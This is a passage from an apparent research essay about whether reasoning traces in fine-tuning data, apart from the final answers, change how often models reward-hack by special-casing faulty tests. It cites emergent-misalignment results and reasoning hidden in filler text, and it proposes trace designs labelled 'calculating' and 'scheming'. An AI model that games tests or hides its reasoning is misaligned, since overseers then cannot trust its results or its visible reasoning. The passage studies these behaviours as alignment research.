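| Honest | 10% | 20% | +10 points |
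| Bad | 30% | 60% | +30 points |

Traces have an effect in both rows even when the answers stay the same, so in that sense they act "independently of the final answer." But the size of the effect depends on the answers, because it is 10 points in one row and 30 in the other. An experiment that uses only honest answers measures the effect in the first row and can't predict the effect in the second.

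The choice of scale also affects whether the effect of bad traces appears to depend on the answer. Bad traces double the hack rate in both rows, but they multiply the odds of a hack by 2.25 in the first row and 3.5 in the second. Anyone who claims that the two effects are independent therefore has to specify the scale.

There may be no single way to divide responsibility for the hacking between traces and answers, although the phrase might also suggest that there is. Suppose a developer replaces bad traces and bad answers with good ones, and the hack rate falls from 60% to 10%. If the developer fixes the traces first, the rate falls by 30 points, and fixing the answers then lowers it by another 20. If the developer fixes the answers first, the rate falls by 40 points, and fixing the traces lowers it by another 10. Both accounts are correct, so there is no single correct figure for how much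 of the 50-point drop is due to the traces.

Another weakness of the table is that trace and answer agree in two of its cells and conflict in the other two. If agreement itself increases hacking, the rates would show the same pattern as a trace effect that depends on the answer. Under either explanation, the evidence is that the rates in the agreeing cells (10 + 60) add up to 20 more than those in the conflicting cells (20 + 30). To tell the explanations apart, researchers need bad traces that lead naturally to honest code, such as one where the model wants to special-case a test but decides that a reviewer would notice. They also need innocent traces that lead to special-cased code, perhaps because the model mistakes the faulty test for part of the specification.

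### What a null result means

If valid and invalid traces lead to equal accuracy, validity was not necessary for that score, but the traces may still have improved accuracy a great deal. In iGSM, lightly shuffled traces worked about as well as valid ones on the longest problems, and both beat the no-trace control by about 40 points. Without that control, a reader might conclude from the tie that the traces were irrelevant. Puduppully and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that chain of thought doesn't matter.

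The strength of a null result also depends on the experiment's precision. Suppose two groups of three runs have the same average accuracy, and each group has a standard deviation of 4.4 points, as the Greek models did. The 95% interval for the true difference would still run from about −10 to +10 points. Before training, researchers should decide what range of differences would be too small to matter, and report equivalence only if the whole interval falls inside that range.

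The test prompts may also fail to reveal what the model learned. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to their standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked the model to format its answer as a Python string. A model trained on poisonous fish recipes gave some misaligned answers when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but none when the user was bored on a road trip. These experiments varied the answers in the training data, but a disposition learned from traces could be just as easy to miss, so the tests need some prompts that resemble the training examples.

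Training can also leave the overall rate of hacking unchanged if it makes a model think about cheating more often but act on the thought less often. Counting how often each kind of reasoning trace appears, and how often a hack follows it, would reveal this.

### Reinforcement learning, larger models and other behaviours

Reinforcement learning doesn't fit this design well, because the model generates its own training data. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on different traces and then give both the same reinforcement learning. This would test whether the difference between them lasts, but it would stop being a fixed-answer experiment once the copies began to answer differently.

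Results from fine-tuning don't establish whether reinforcement learning generalizes better or worse. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning tends to memorize traces while reinforcement learning transfers better. But when Ren and colleagues compared the two on the same model and problems, with the same number of updates, fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests. They caution that the total computation wasn't equal and that reinforcement learning depends heavily on the design of the reward. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) treats the strategy a model learns as central to how reinforcement learning generalizes, which suggests that comparisons between training methods also need to account for the strategies learned.

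Model size can change the direction of an effect, as it did with Ren and colleagues' long traces. Chandra and colleagues tested no model above 9 billion parameters, and the iGSM models were far smaller. Results at several sizes could suggest a trend, but extending it to frontier models would still be a guess.

An effect on one behaviour does not predict the effect on another. In *TraceForge*, models trained on the five training sets scored within 1.6 points of each other on each of three multiple-choice tests without reasoning, but more than 50 points apart on programming tests with reasoning. Training on long mathematical traces can improve a model's mathematics and weaken its safety. A study that measures only accuracy therefore provides almost no evidence about honesty.

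### From text to internal computation

A fixed-answer experiment controls the text a model trains on, but not the computation the model learns to perform. A model can perform useful computation that the text doesn't describe, since even meaningless filler can improve its accuracy. In *Reading Between the Dots*, filler raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on a simple addition task from 54% to about 72%.

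A model can learn to write the same text as another model without learning the computation the other model does while writing it. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* describes an experiment that trained Qwen3-235B on filler text from Claude Opus 4.5, along with the answers. Opus did better on arithmetic when it wrote filler first. Qwen learned to write the filler and its accuracy improved, but it did just as well without the filler. This held whether the loss covered the full output or only the answer.

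Evidence that a trace affects the answer also doesn't show how it does so. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) exchanged arithmetic traces between a model after supervised fine-tuning and the same model after its full training. Traces from the fully trained version raised accuracy by 7 points in the first model and 4 in the second. Yet none of the three interventions supported a simple account of how either version carried digits. So if training on suspicious traces increases hacking, we can conclude that the traces caused the increase, but not that the model now has the motive they describe.

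### A stronger experiment

Programming exercises with faulty tests would be a good setting because identical answers are easy to obtain when programs are one line long. Seven groups would cover the main comparisons.

| Group | Reasoning trace | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Solves the exercise and ignores the faulty test | Honest |
| Principled | Considers special-casing and rejects it as dishonest | Honest |
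| Calculating | Wants to special-case but expects a reviewer to notice | Honest |
| Swapped | A plain trace from another exercise | Honest |
| No trace | None | Honest |
| Mistaken | Takes the faulty test for part of the specification | Special-cased |
| Scheming | Decides to special-case in order to pass | Special-cased |

The central comparison is between the principled and calculating groups. Their traces both discuss cheating and lead coherently to honest code, so they differ mainly in motive. One model should write all the traces, and the researchers should match them for length, familiarity and how well they lead to the code. The trace and the code should each account for half of the loss. A second version should exclude the traces from the loss, and a third should use a different model to write the traces and a student from another model family.

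If the starting model already reasons, the no-trace group can use a format from *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, in which each example contains an empty reasoning block that doesn't contribute to the loss. This avoids training the model to write empty traces.

With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 17 runs per group, or 119 in total. Hack rates may be more or less noisy than accuracy, so a pilot would be needed to determine the number of runs. Testing whether the motive matters more with special-cased code than with honest code takes about twice as many runs for the same precision, because that comparison involves four averages instead of two.

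Researchers should then test every model on new exercises with faulty tests, on other opportunities to cheat, such as an editable score file, and on questions about honesty outside programming. Only some of the prompts should resemble the training data. They should run each test with thinking on and off. With thinking off, they should write the start of the program for the model and disallow comments, so that it can't reason in its answer instead. They should also swap reasoning traces between the trained models, to see whether a difference comes from the text of the traces or from the weights.

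| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Only the answers matter | The principled and calculating groups hack at clearly different rates |
| The motive in the trace matters | Those two groups differ by less than 5 points on every test, including prompts like the training data |
| Any discussion of cheating increases hacking | The principled group hacks no more than the plain group |
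| Extra text explains the gain in accuracy | The plain group is more accurate than the swapped group |
| The effect requires written reasoning | The difference between groups is just as large with thinking off |
| The effect comes directly from the weights | The difference disappears with thinking off |
| The writer's hidden traits cause the effect | The difference remains with another writer and another model family |
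| The effect of motive doesn't depend on the answer | The scheming and mistaken groups differ by much more, or much less, than the calculating and principled groups |

The results with thinking turned off are informative only if the models still hack at a measurable rate. If every group's hacking rate falls to nearly zero without reasoning, the difference between groups will disappear whether or not the traces changed the weights directly. The researchers would then need exercises on which the original model sometimes special-cases the code without reasoning first.
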